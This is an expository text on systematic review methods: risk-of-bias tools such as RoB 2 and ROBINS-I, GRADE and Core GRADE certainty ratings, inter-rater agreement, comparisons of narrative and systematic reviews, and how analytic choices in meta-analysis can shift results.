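A review that includes every relevant study can still mislead if it treats sound and flawed studies alike. Suppose four well-run trials of equal size find that a migraine drug prevents 0, 0, 2 and 2 headache days a month, an average of 1 day. An author who omits one of the trials that found no benefit gets an average of 1.33 days. A reviewer who includes all four, plus a badly run trial of the same size that found a benefit of 3 days, gets an average of 1.4. The usual weights in a meta-analysis don't prevent this, because they depend on how precise each trial's estimate is, not on whether its comparison was fair.

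*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of corticosteroids for people in hospital with pneumonia. In three trials with a low risk of bias and 1,288 patients, the drugs shortened the hospital stay by an average of 1.0 days. In six trials with a high risk of bias and 359 patients, they shortened it by 4.4 days. Pooling all nine would have given a reduction of roughly 2 days. The reviewers relied on the three trials with a low risk of bias.

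The Dutch team that reviewed vitamin C in 1989 dealt with this problem by scoring each trial's quality out of 12. But a total score lets several minor strengths make up for one serious flaw. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) write in *RoB 2* that "quality" can also include features that have little to do with bias, such as whether the researchers calculated their sample size. In 2008 Cochrane introduced a tool that assessed risk of bias instead of quality, and RoB 2 is its successor.

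### How RoB 2 works

An assessor using RoB 2 rates one result of a randomised trial, such as headache days after three months, rather than the whole trial. They answer a set of fairly factual questions in each of five domains with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) sets out the domains, which a trial of the migraine drug can illustrate.

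Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. It fails if recruiters can find out which treatment comes next. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get a placebo might turn away someone with severe migraines, or delay their entry until the next treatment is the drug. Assessors therefore check that the sequence of treatments was random and hidden, and look for suspicious differences between the groups at the start. Researchers can always hide the sequence, even when blinding is impossible, as in comparisons of surgery with drugs.

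The next domain covers departures from the intended treatment. If patients know they are taking the placebo, more of them may start using another painkiller, which would hide a real benefit. Assessors also check that the researchers analysed patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to. Patients who keep taking a drug may differ from those who stop, so comparing only those who stayed on their treatment can undo the randomisation.

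Missing data cause bias when the reason they are missing is related to the outcome. For example, if patients whose headaches get worse on a drug stop filling in their diaries, the remaining diaries will make the drug look better than it is.

Knowing who received which treatment can affect how outcomes are measured. A patient who knows they took the drug may not bother to record a mild headache. Deaths are much harder to misjudge, so an unblinded trial can have a high risk of bias for pain but a low risk of bias for mortality.

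The last domain is selection of the reported result. Researchers who measure headaches at several times and in several ways can publish the most favourable figure. Assessors compare the paper with a plan finalised before the researchers saw the unblinded data.

The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain rating, and "some concerns" in several domains can make it high risk. Assessors may override the algorithm if they give a reason. The developers left out trial funding, although researchers have linked it to trial results, because they expected any effect to come through the five domains. Assessors also depend on what the trialists report, so a fabricated trial with a flawless description of its methods could be rated low risk.

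For studies without randomisation, many reviewers use ROBINS-I, which has seven domains according to *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies*. Four match the last four in RoB 2. The other three are confounding, the selection of participants and the classification of treatments, such as whether the researchers correctly recorded who took the drug. The ratings for risk of bias are low, moderate, serious and critical. In the revised version, assessors start by listing the confounders that matter for the question, and can stop early if a study is clearly at critical risk.

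### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, define certainty as how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest. More than 100 organisations use GRADE, including the World Health Organization.

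Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I may start non-randomised studies at high, but they should then nearly always take off two levels for the lack of randomisation. Any body of evidence can lose levels for five reasons:

- Risk of bias: much of the evidence comes from flawed studies.
- Inconsistency: the studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why.
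- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval is too wide to support a clear conclusion.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results are probably missing.

Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level for each problem, and can lower it by two for a very severe one. In the migraine example from the discussion of protocols, four of ten equal-sized trials were favourable and six showed no difference, with an average benefit of 0.8 days a month. Reviewers might judge seven of those trials, including all four favourable ones, to have a high risk of bias.

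| Step | Judgement | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | All ten trials are randomised | High |
| Risk of bias | High-risk trials carry 70% of the weight | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | Results differ and the reviewers have no explanation | Low |
| Indirectness | Patients and doses match the question | Low |
| Imprecision | The 95% confidence interval, 0.2 to 1.4 days, excludes no effect | Low |
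| Publication bias | No sign of missing trials | Low |

Because the certainty is low, the reviewers would conclude that the drug "may" reduce headaches. They would write "probably" if the certainty were moderate. Their judgement about imprecision also depends on the question they are asking. If they want to know whether the drug prevents at least one headache day a month, the confidence interval includes effects both above and below that threshold, so they would rate the evidence down again, to very low.

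The same trials can give different levels of certainty for different outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues use the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. It found high-certainty evidence that stockings cut the risk of symptomless deep vein clots by about 90%, but low-certainty evidence that they reduced swelling, because the researchers assessed swelling without blinding and used an unvalidated measure.

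Reviewers can also rate evidence up, usually when it comes from non-randomised studies. They may add one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because confounding is unlikely to explain such a large effect. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would justify one extra level.

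A dose-response pattern can also raise the evidence's rating by a level, but it can mislead. In several studies, pancreatic cancer was more common among people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. Schünemann and colleagues also allow rating up when all the plausible confounding would have made the observed effect smaller.

### Core GRADE and the choice of threshold

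GRADE guidance has grown long and scattered. In 2025 Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's main developers, and other methodologists published a simpler version, Core GRADE, in seven *BMJ* articles. The GRADE working group has not formally endorsed it, and Cochrane's GRADE methods group describes the *GRADE Book* as the official source.

Core GRADE users classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias and then compare the weight of each group. If high-risk studies carry more than about 55% to 65% of the weight, reviewers pool all the studies and usually rate the evidence down. If low-risk studies carry at least 35% to 45%, reviewers compare the two groups' results. They use only the low-risk studies if the results differ substantially, as in the pneumonia review, and pool all the studies if the results are similar. In both cases, they do not rate the evidence down.

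Reviewers should also consider which way any bias would push the result. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors who knew that a patient was taking an extra drug would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the lack of blinding made that finding more convincing.

These rules leave reviewers to decide how many flaws make a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that required only one high-risk item, another that required two of seven, and a third that required three of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and a higher one questionable.

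The number of serious flaws that makes a trial high-risk can change a review's conclusion. Suppose the migraine reviewers labelled seven trials high-risk because each had at least one serious flaw, but only the four favourable trials had two. If the reviewers require two flaws, the high-risk trials carry just 40% of the weight, and their results differ from those of the other six. Under Core GRADE, the reviewers would then use only the six low-risk trials, which are consistent because all of them found no benefit. If those six are large enough to be precise, the conclusion changes from "the drug may help" with low certainty under the one-flaw rule to "the drug does not help" with high certainty under the two-flaw rule.

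### Measuring agreement

If ratings matter this much, two competent people should give the same ones. Counting how often they do is not enough, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. Suppose two raters assess 100 studies:

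| | Rater B: low risk | Rater B: high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low risk | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: high risk | 10 | 10 |

Two reviewers agree on 80 of 100 studies, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 80% of the studies low-risk. If they rated independently, both would say "low" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say "high" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

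Gwet's coefficient (AC1) uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of studies that the raters put in one of them. Here that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, and the coefficient is 0.48 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.71. On a common scale, the kappa of 0.375 is "fair" and the Gwet's coefficient of 0.71 is "substantial", although the ratings are identical. Readers therefore can't directly compare kappa from one study with Gwet's coefficient from another.

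The gap between kappa and Gwet's coefficient widens when nearly all studies get the same rating. If two raters agree on 92 of 100 studies and each calls 95 low-risk, kappa is 0.16 and Gwet's coefficient is 0.91. Each rater has flagged five studies as high-risk, but only one study is on both lists, so a reviewer who needs to know which trials to distrust has good reason to worry. Some researchers nonetheless see such a low kappa as misleading.

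### How well raters agree

Experienced reviewers agree poorly when they use RoB 2 without preparation. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently assess the main outcome of 70 randomly chosen trials. The multi-rater kappa for the overall rating was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Kappa was highest for randomisation, at 0.45, and lowest for departures from the intended treatment, at 0.04 when raters assessed the effect of being assigned to a treatment. Raters took an average of 28 minutes to assess each outcome.

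The older Cochrane tool had similar problems. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane authors' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with those of blinded outside raters. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.02. The Cochrane authors rated 66 trials high-risk, while the outside raters rated 31 high-risk. For 45 trials, the Cochrane authors chose "high" and the outside raters chose "unclear", a category that RoB 2 no longer has. As with RoB 2, agreement was better on whether the trial had a random sequence (kappa 0.62). Trial reports often state this directly, while other domains require raters to guess what patients or doctors would have done.

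Preparation seems to improve agreement. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, describes how four raters used RoB 2 for a Cochrane review of 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. They began with a practice round on five trials, where kappa was −0.15 and each trial took almost three hours. They then wrote instructions on how to answer each question for this disease and treatment. Kappa rose to 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11, and the time fell to 41 minutes per trial. The practice round and the instructions took about 40 hours.

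The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier trials. Shared instructions can also make raters agree on a wrong answer. Because the instructions were specific to one review, another team reviewing the same topic could write different ones and reach different ratings, even if agreement within each team was high.

Agreement on non-randomised studies is no better at first. When five raters applied ROBINS-I to 31 cohort studies, kappa for the overall rating was 0.06. In *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*, Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues had two pairs of reviewers use ROBINS-I on 44 studies before and after training. Agreement improved overall and in every domain except the classification of treatments, where it fell from moderate to slight. They measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, so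 a "moderate" result in their study may reflect less agreement than a "moderate" kappa.

Reviewers agree more when they use GRADE. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Inter-rater reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members.

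Those figures are intraclass correlations rather than kappas, according to Xie and Machado (2021) in *Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation (GRADE)*. Intraclass correlations treat a disagreement between "high" and "moderate" as smaller than one between "high" and "very low". The figures also appear to describe the average of two people's ratings. Mustafa and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.84 for three or four raters, as the standard formula for averages predicts. By that formula, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.49 for the students and 0.56 for the members.

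GRADE still clearly improved on the raters' first impressions, though by then they had also looked at the evidence a second time. Some of the agreement may come from the starting levels, which require little judgement. Xie and Machado report much lower agreement on some of the separate steps, with kappas of 0.06 to 0.41 for risk of bias and 0.18 to 0.21 for imprecision. Discussing the evidence and agreeing on a joint rating did not make pairs more reliable. Cochrane recommends that two people rate the evidence independently and then reach a consensus, which may catch careless mistakes but did not make different pairs agree more in this study.

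### Does judgement let bias back in?

Critics can object that appraisal gives reviewers another way to discard inconvenient studies. A reviewer who dislikes a trial's result can rate the trial high-risk and exclude it from the main analysis, instead of leaving it out of the review. When trained raters disagree as much as Minozzi's did, the reviewer can defend either rating. This bias may be harder to notice than an omission because it looks like rigour. Appraisal can also make weak studies look credible. A letter to the *BMJ* responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies.

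Disagreement between reviewers does not by itself show selective appraisal, in which reviewers judge trials more harshly when they dislike the results. Random errors also cause disagreement, but they add noise to a review without pushing it in one direction. The studies of reliability did not test for selective appraisal. Teams could reduce the risk of it by hiding the results from the people who rate the methods, and by stating in the protocol how many flaws make a trial high-risk.

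Defenders of appraisal reply that every reviewer makes these judgements, but a systematic reviewer has to make them in public. Schünemann and colleagues accept that GRADE ratings are judgements, but say these judgements operate "within a transparent structure". RoB 2 assessors should support their answers with quotations from the trial report and explain any override. Someone who disagrees with the migraine reviewers can see which seven trials they called high-risk, reclassify three and recalculate the result.

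This reply is convincing only if reviewers publish enough detail and someone checks it. Minozzi and colleagues (2022) found that many reviews had applied RoB 2 to whole trials instead of to each outcome, against its instructions. They also found that weaker reviews were more likely to do so. A reader can't tell from such a rating whether the reviewers distrusted a trial's figures on pain, on deaths or on both.

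### Do the ratings predict which results are wrong?

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which trials are biased. Guyatt and colleagues say that nobody knows how often risk of bias turns into actual bias, or is ever likely to know. A trial can lack a safeguard and still get the right result. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, those given it reached full feeding 4.2 days sooner in the trials at low risk of bias and 3.5 days sooner in the trials at high risk, a difference that chance could easily explain.

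The pneumonia trials seem to show the opposite, with an effect more than four times as large in the high-risk group. But the high-risk trials were also much smaller, averaging 60 patients against 429. Small trials with disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished, which could produce the same pattern even if the flaws in their methods didn't bias the results.

Researchers have studied particular safeguards more systematically, by comparing trials that had a given safeguard with trials that lacked it across many meta-analyses. RoB 2 drew on a review of that work. Guyatt and colleagues cite similar evidence that blinding the people who assess outcomes matters more when the outcome is subjective. This evidence helps justify the questions in RoB 2, but does not validate the overall rating that assessors reach by combining the answers.

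A GRADE rating also implies a forecast, since estimates rated as high certainty should change less after larger trials. Researchers can test this by checking whether later trials overturned results with old ratings of "low" more often than those rated "high". The raters must not know the later results. Someone rating the small trials of magnesium for heart attacks now, for example, may mark them down because they know the large trial contradicted them.

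## Do systematic reviews reach less biased conclusions than narrative reviews?

Even a careful systematic review can reach the same conclusion that an expert would have written from memory. To find out whether the method matters, researchers have compared systematic and narrative reviews of the same topic. Some compared how strongly the reviewers worded their conclusions, and others compared which trials the reviewers cited. Neither comparison directly shows which reviewers were right.

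### How strongly reviewers word their conclusions

Thomas-Odenthal, Molero and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of review method on the conclusions of clinical reviews*, collected 50 reviews on whether diet affects depression. One researcher copied out the conclusions, and another sorted them by strength without knowing which kind of review each came from. "Diet and nutrition are central determinants of mental health" counted as strong. A claim that diet "may prevent" depression counted as moderate, and a conclusion that mentioned only an association counted as weak. The abstracts divided as follows:

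| Conclusion in the abstract | Narrative reviews | Systematic reviews without meta-analysis | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 (33%) | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| Moderate | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Weak | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The odds of a stronger conclusion were about nine times as high in narrative reviews as in the other two groups combined, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 36.8. In the discussion sections, the odds ratio was 3.0, and the interval (0.95 to 9.6) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Strong recommendations were also more common in the discussion sections of narrative reviews (14 of 24) than in those of the other reviews (3 of 26).

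A cautious conclusion can still be inaccurate. A reviewer who ends every abstract with "more research is needed" will never get a "strong" rating, but will mislead readers whenever a treatment works. Antman's experts made roughly this mistake about clot-dissolving drugs. To establish how strong the conclusions should have been, Thomas-Odenthal and colleagues therefore pooled the randomised trials themselves and rated the results with GRADE. Four trials with 216 people had tested diet as a treatment for depression, and chance could explain the apparent benefit. Two trials of prevention found almost no effect. In 15 other trials, a healthier diet slightly reduced depressive symptoms. The certainty of the evidence was low for prevention and very low for the rest, so it did not justify a strong conclusion.

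This standard is reasonable but not neutral. It relies on the methods systematic reviewers use, and three of the study's four authors had written one of the meta-analyses in the sample. The study also excluded another team's meta-analysis because it contained serious errors. If that paper drew a strong conclusion, leaving it out made meta-analysts look more careful than they are.

It is also unclear what made the systematic reviewers cautious. All but three of their 26 reviews were rated critically low on AMSTAR 2, so most lacked several of the safeguards meant to reduce bias. Quality varied too little to test whether the better reviews were more cautious. Narrative reviewers used fewer studies, an average of 11 against 20, but adjusting for this made little difference to the results.

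Who writes a review may matter more than its format. Members of the International Society for Nutritional Psychiatry Research, which had published very strong claims about diet and mental health, wrote 11 of the 24 narrative reviews but only one of the 14 meta-analyses. Their odds of a stronger conclusion in the abstract were 4.5 times those of other authors. Enthusiasts may prefer to write narrative reviews, in which case the format did not cause their enthusiasm. Thomas-Odenthal and colleagues describe no adjustment for membership of the society.

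### Which trials reviewers cite

Schmidt and Gøtzsche (2005) measured selection more directly in *Of mites and men*, a study of asthma reviews and one of the two papers that Duyx and colleagues overlooked. They started with the 28 randomised trials in a Cochrane review of ways to reduce house dust mites, such as mattress covers and chemical sprays. The Cochrane reviewers had found no benefit for people with asthma. Schmidt and Gøtzsche then found 70 narrative reviews on the subject, and 63 of them recommended physical measures such as covers or washing.

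Twenty-four of the narrative reviews cited no randomised trials. Those that cited trials of physical measures tended to favour trials that supported their advice. Of the 38 that recommended the measures, 27 favoured positive trials. All four that did not recommend them favoured negative trials.

The most cited trial had only seven patients per group. Its significant result came from a test of how the airways react to histamine, not from patients' symptoms, and that part of the trial was not blinded. When Schmidt and Gøtzsche repeated the calculation using data from a graph in the trial report, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.07).

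Gøtzsche had co-written the Cochrane review that served as the benchmark, and he chose a topic on which he already thought other reviewers were wrong. But a later British trial, which randomly assigned 732 patients with mite allergy to allergen-blocking or placebo covers, supports him. The real covers reduced allergen levels in the first six months, but lung function, symptoms and use of medication were much the same in both groups. On this question, at least, the systematic review was a better guide than most of the narrative ones.

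Selection can be just as severe when there are few trials to choose from. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined reviews of whether people should change the fat in their diet after a heart attack. Just four randomised trials that met Leng's criteria came out before an American consensus conference settled official advice in 1984, all of them between 1965 and 1968. Of these, only the Oslo trial supported the diet. Of the 62 reviews that cited any of the four, 28 said that the trials supported the diet, and 23 of those cited only the Oslo trial.

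Reviewers who reached no clear conclusion made 68% of the citations they could have made to the four trials, compared with 56% for those who opposed the diet and 33% for those who supported it. Opponents also cited selectively, and five of the 17 cited only trials that supported their position.

Leng leaves open whether reviewers chose trials to fit their opinions or formed their opinions from the few trials they knew. Some evidence supports the second explanation. All 27 reviews that cited only one trial cited Oslo, even the three that opposed the diet. Oslo was the only trial with statistically significant results, and its findings appeared in four journals, so it was probably the easiest to find.

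An uninformed reviewer who searched systematically would find the other three trials, and a partisan one would have to give a reason for excluding them. Recent meta-analyses that include all four trials have found no significant effect on heart attacks or deaths. But none of the 62 reviewers described a systematic search, so Leng's study shows what can go wrong in narrative reviews but doesn't test whether systematic reviewers would have done better.

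### Do later authors take notice?

A systematic review can be right and still have little influence on later papers. Twelve of the dust mite reviews came out at least two years after the Cochrane review. Six cited it, but only one declined to recommend physical measures because of its findings. Another dismissed the methods in the trials as out of date.

*Directing scientists away from potentially biased publications* (Salandra, Criscuolo and Salter, 2021) tested whether Cochrane's warnings about individual papers affect how often those papers are cited. The study matched papers that Cochrane reviewers had rated at high risk of bias from selective reporting with similar papers rated low-risk, and compared their citations after the reviews appeared. The high-risk papers received 7.9% fewer citations a year than the low-risk ones. The gap was widest three to four years after the review, and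 it was larger when the reviewers had explained their rating at length.

This effect is small. A paper that would have had 50 citations over five years would get about 46. Duyx and colleagues found a much larger citation advantage for significant results. Papers rated high-risk also did not differ significantly from those rated unclear. Cochrane's ratings therefore protect the conclusions of its own reviews much more than they change which papers other scientists cite.

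### Checking pooled results against larger trials

A large trial published after a meta-analysis gives an independent check on the pooled result. *Discrepancies Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues, 1997) compared 12 trials of at least 1,000 patients, published in four leading journals, with 19 earlier meta-analyses on similar topics, covering 40 outcomes. According to the editorial *The Promise and Problems of Meta-Analysis*, agreement was only somewhat better than chance, with kappas in the range usually called slight to fair.

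Part of the disagreement between meta-analyses and large trials comes from comparing whether their results were statistically significant. Suppose a treatment works and each has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. One will be significant and the other not in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if neither is biased. *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* (1996) compared the sizes of the effects instead and found that the results were usually compatible. It offered plausible reasons for 10 of the 15 disagreements it found. The suggested reason was a difference in underlying risk between patients in the large and small trials in five of the ten, and publication bias in only one.

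*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) is the newest and largest comparison. It examined 82 trials with more than 10,000 participants each. For each treatment, it divided the odds ratio in the mega-trials by the odds ratio in the smaller ones, so a result above 1 means the smaller trials made the treatment look better. The average for the trials' main outcomes was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), so there was no overall difference.

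However, someone reading a meta-analysis before the mega-trial would have seen only the earlier small trials. When Kastrati and colleagues left out small trials published later, the ratio rose to 1.05 (1.01 to 1.10), which means the early trials modestly exaggerated the benefit. For example, if the early trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the mega-trial would be expected to give about 0.84, a 16% reduction in the odds instead of 20%. But most of the mega-trials concerned heart disease, and the smaller trials they were compared with were often fairly large, so the gap could be wider in fields where all the trials are small.

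These studies, like comparisons with preregistered replications, test whether pooled estimates are correct, not whether they are better than the conclusions of narrative reviews. A meta-analysis could disagree with many later trials and still be more reliable than a narrative review. To find out which is more reliable, researchers would need to check the narrative reviews against the same trials.

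### The missing experiment

In all the comparisons above, the reviewers chose their own method. A fair test would take questions on which a large trial was about to report, assign each one at random to a narrative or a systematic reviewer, and see whose conclusions the trial supported. No such experiment seems to exist, and it would be expensive. If narrative reviewers were right 60% of the time and systematic reviewers 75%, the experiment would need about 150 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

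Cooper and Rosenthal (1980), in *Statistical versus traditional procedures for summarizing research findings*, came closest to testing this. As Cook and Leviton describe it, they randomly assigned graduate students and academics to review a set of related studies using either meta-analysis or the traditional method. Those who used meta-analysis saw more support for the effect.

This is the reverse of the pattern in the reviews of diet and depression, where the meta-analysts were the most cautious. A likely reason is that traditional reviewers discount studies that are not significant on their own, even when pooling them would give a significant result. If pooling makes reviewers bolder, it can't explain the caution of the diet meta-analysts. Their search, their appraisal of the studies or their prior opinions are more likely explanations.

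All of Cooper and Rosenthal's participants received the same studies, so the experiment tested how people combine evidence, not how they select it. Leng mentions another experiment, by Bushman and Wells, on availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Bushman and Wells argue that this bias makes selection more likely in narrative reviews than in reviews with a fixed procedure for finding and assessing studies.

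Without a full experiment, researchers could match reviews more closely. In *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche paired reviews of the same two drugs for the same disease published within two years of each other. Pairing narrative and systematic reviews this way would at least ensure that both reviewers had nearly the same trials available.

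### The case for narrative reviews

Narrative reviews are still the most common kind of review in medical journals, according to *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature* (2026). Faggion and colleagues raised the argument that narrative reviews may be inherently biased and should not count as scientific work, because nobody can reproduce them. Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud (2018) replied in *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?* Two decades earlier, Greenhalgh had used Pauling's vitamin C book to teach doctors the case for systematic reviews.

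Greenhalgh and colleagues distinguish problems that need data from problems that need insight. A systematic review suits the first kind, such as whether a drug works for a particular group of patients. But doctors and policy makers often need to understand why something works in one place and fails in another. In one of their examples, peer influence may help people stop smoking where society disapproves of smoking, but not where it still seems sophisticated. Averaging the results from both places would hide this difference, which is the most useful finding. Some kinds of narrative review have explicit methods for studying such differences.

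They also argue that an unbiased review is of little use if the reviewers asked the wrong question. Greenhalgh reviewed research on telehealth, or remote monitoring and care, for people with heart failure. Almost all of the 32 existing systematic reviews, seven reviews of those reviews and six very large trials concluded that more research was needed on the same narrow question of whether the technology works. Researchers had paid much less attention to patients' other illnesses, what patients wanted, and the organisational obstacles to using telehealth. Greenhalgh concluded that more trials were unlikely to explain why so few services had adopted it.

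This is a good argument against ranking every systematic review above every narrative one. Petticrew (2015), in *Time to rethink the systematic review catechism?*, similarly warns that the usual principles work well for simple questions but can be too narrow for complex ones. A protocol doesn't prevent this problem, because a team can follow it perfectly and still answer an unnecessary question.

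Greenhalgh and colleagues' defence of narrative reviews is less convincing as an answer to the charge of selective citation. They accept that narrative reviewers may cherry-pick, but reply that a good one selects evidence "judiciously and purposively" for its relevance to policy. A partisan reviewer would say the same, and one way to tell the two apart is to check whether they apply their reasons for choosing studies to unwelcome results as well. Some of the dust mite reviewers said that long trials were the relevant ones, which could be a sound judgement. Yet the non-randomised study that the reviews cited most often, which had very positive results, lasted only a month and had ten patients per group.

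The dust mite and heart attack reviewers were advising on whether a treatment works, which is the sort of question that Greenhalgh and colleagues would leave to a systematic review, not the kind of work they defend. Even a reviewer who wanted to explain why the Oslo diet trial succeeded would have needed to discuss the three trials that didn't.

Greenhalgh and colleagues say that narrative reviewers must faithfully represent the evidence and how they used it, but think it misleading to tell them to concentrate on explicit search strategies and strict inclusion criteria. Strict criteria could exclude the varied sources that an interpretive review needs, but documenting the search would let readers see what the reviewer found and left out without excluding those sources. The telehealth review depended on thorough searching, because Greenhalgh had to find dozens of reviews to show that researchers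 kept asking the same question.

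## Would two teams reach the same answer?

Two careful teams can find the same studies and still reach different conclusions, because reviewers have to decide which results to use and how to combine them. These decisions are called analyst degrees of freedom, and a protocol usually settles only some of them.

### The choices that remain after a complete search

*Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?* (Voracek, Kossmeier and Tran, 2019) separates choices about which data to pool from choices about how to pool them. Whether to include a borderline study is a "which" choice. Some researchers believe that having older brothers makes a man more likely to be gay. *The fraternal birth-order effect as a statistical artefact* reports that one meta-analysis of this idea excluded one of the largest samples because it identified gay people by same-sex marriage. The same meta-analysis included studies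 that had classified men by their physical arousal in a laboratory, and others that had labelled children as young as two "prehomosexual". The team had reasons for these rules, but another team could reasonably have chosen the opposite ones.

Reviewers also choose which results to take from each study. A migraine trial may report both headache days and severe attacks, each at one month and at six months.

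Each team then has to choose an effect measure. If a drug cuts the risk of stroke from 20% to 10% in one trial and from 2% to 1% in another, the risk ratio is 0.5 in both, so the trials agree. A team that uses the difference in risk gets 10 percentage points in one trial and 1 in the other, and might decide that the trials are too inconsistent to pool.

The statistical model can matter even more. In a fixed-effect model, the analyst assumes that all the trials estimate the same true effect, and weights them by precision alone. In a random-effects model, the true effect can differ between trials, so the analyst adds an estimate of that variation to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights. This evens out the weights and gives small trials more influence. Suppose a large trial of the migraine drug finds no benefit, with a standard error of 0.1 days a month, and four small trials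 each find a benefit of 1 day a month, with standard errors of 0.4. The pooled benefit is 0.2 days a month under the fixed-effect model and 0.74 under the usual random-effects model.

Analysts also have to judge how to handle missing data and outliers. If 100 patients take a drug, 50 improve and 20 drop out, an analyst who counts the dropouts as failures gets a success rate of 50%, while one who leaves them out gets 62.5%. Some analysts remove a trial whose result is far from all the others.

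Suppose a team must decide whether to include a borderline study, which outcome, time point, effect measure and statistical model to use, and how to handle dropouts. With two reasonable options for each of these six choices, there are 64 possible analyses. If the drug did nothing and the analyses were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. Real analyses share most of their data, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5% for a reviewer who tries several and reports the best.

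### 9,216 comparisons of two drugs

Palpacuer, Hammas and colleagues (2019), in *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices*, ran such a set of analyses for a real dispute. Nalmefene and naltrexone, two drugs for people with alcohol problems, act in the same way, and *Evaluation in alcohol use disorders* describes them as very similar. No trial had compared them directly, so the team compared each drug's advantage over placebo. The median advantage was 0.19 standard deviations for nalmefene and 0.16 for naltrexone. Subtracting one median from the other would put nalmefene ahead by 0.03, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

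The team found nine trials of nalmefene and 51 of naltrexone, and listed 12 choices that a reviewer might make. Ten were choices between two options, such as whether or not to exclude unpublished trials, trials shorter than 12 weeks or trials with patients of only one sex. The other two, the dose and the outcome, had three options each. Together, these choices allow 9,216 different analyses.

The results ranged from an advantage of 0.37 for nalmefene to one of 0.31 for naltrexone. Nalmefene was significantly better in 425 analyses and naltrexone in 616. In the other 89%, the difference was not significant. The team calls this spread the "vibration of effects". The results at the 1st and 99th percentiles pointed in opposite directions, which the team calls a "Janus effect", after the two-faced Roman god.

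An advocate of either drug could therefore have published a significant result in its favour without inventing any data. But these percentages give every combination of choices equal weight, although few reviewers would defend some of them, so they don't measure the chance that a real review would go wrong. The team removed fixed-effect analyses of inconsistent trials to address one objection, and the range hardly changed. Other choices, such as using the highest dose tested, arguably change the question.

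The team also picked a topic on which reviews already disagreed. Results varied much less when the team compared nalmefene with placebo. All 9,216 analyses favoured nalmefene, and 67% were significant. The nalmefene trials came from two development programmes and had similar designs, whereas researchers had tested naltrexone in many settings. Reviewers have more room to choose a result when the trials are more varied.

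### What a specification curve adds

Voracek and colleagues adapted a related method, specification-curve analysis, for meta-analysis. The analyst lists the defensible combinations of choices, called specifications, runs them all, and plots the results in order of size, with the choices shown under each result. If most of the results at one end of the curve come from trials that measured the same outcome, for example, readers can see that the choice of outcome matters. The analyst can also compare the curve with the curves that would be likely if the true effect were zero.

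Some findings hold up under this treatment. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* tested the claim that more intelligent people tend to be less religious. Of 576 possible specifications, 192 included more than one study. The association was significantly negative in 135 of these and significantly positive in none. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to the reviewers' choice of analysis, though the studies themselves could still be flawed.

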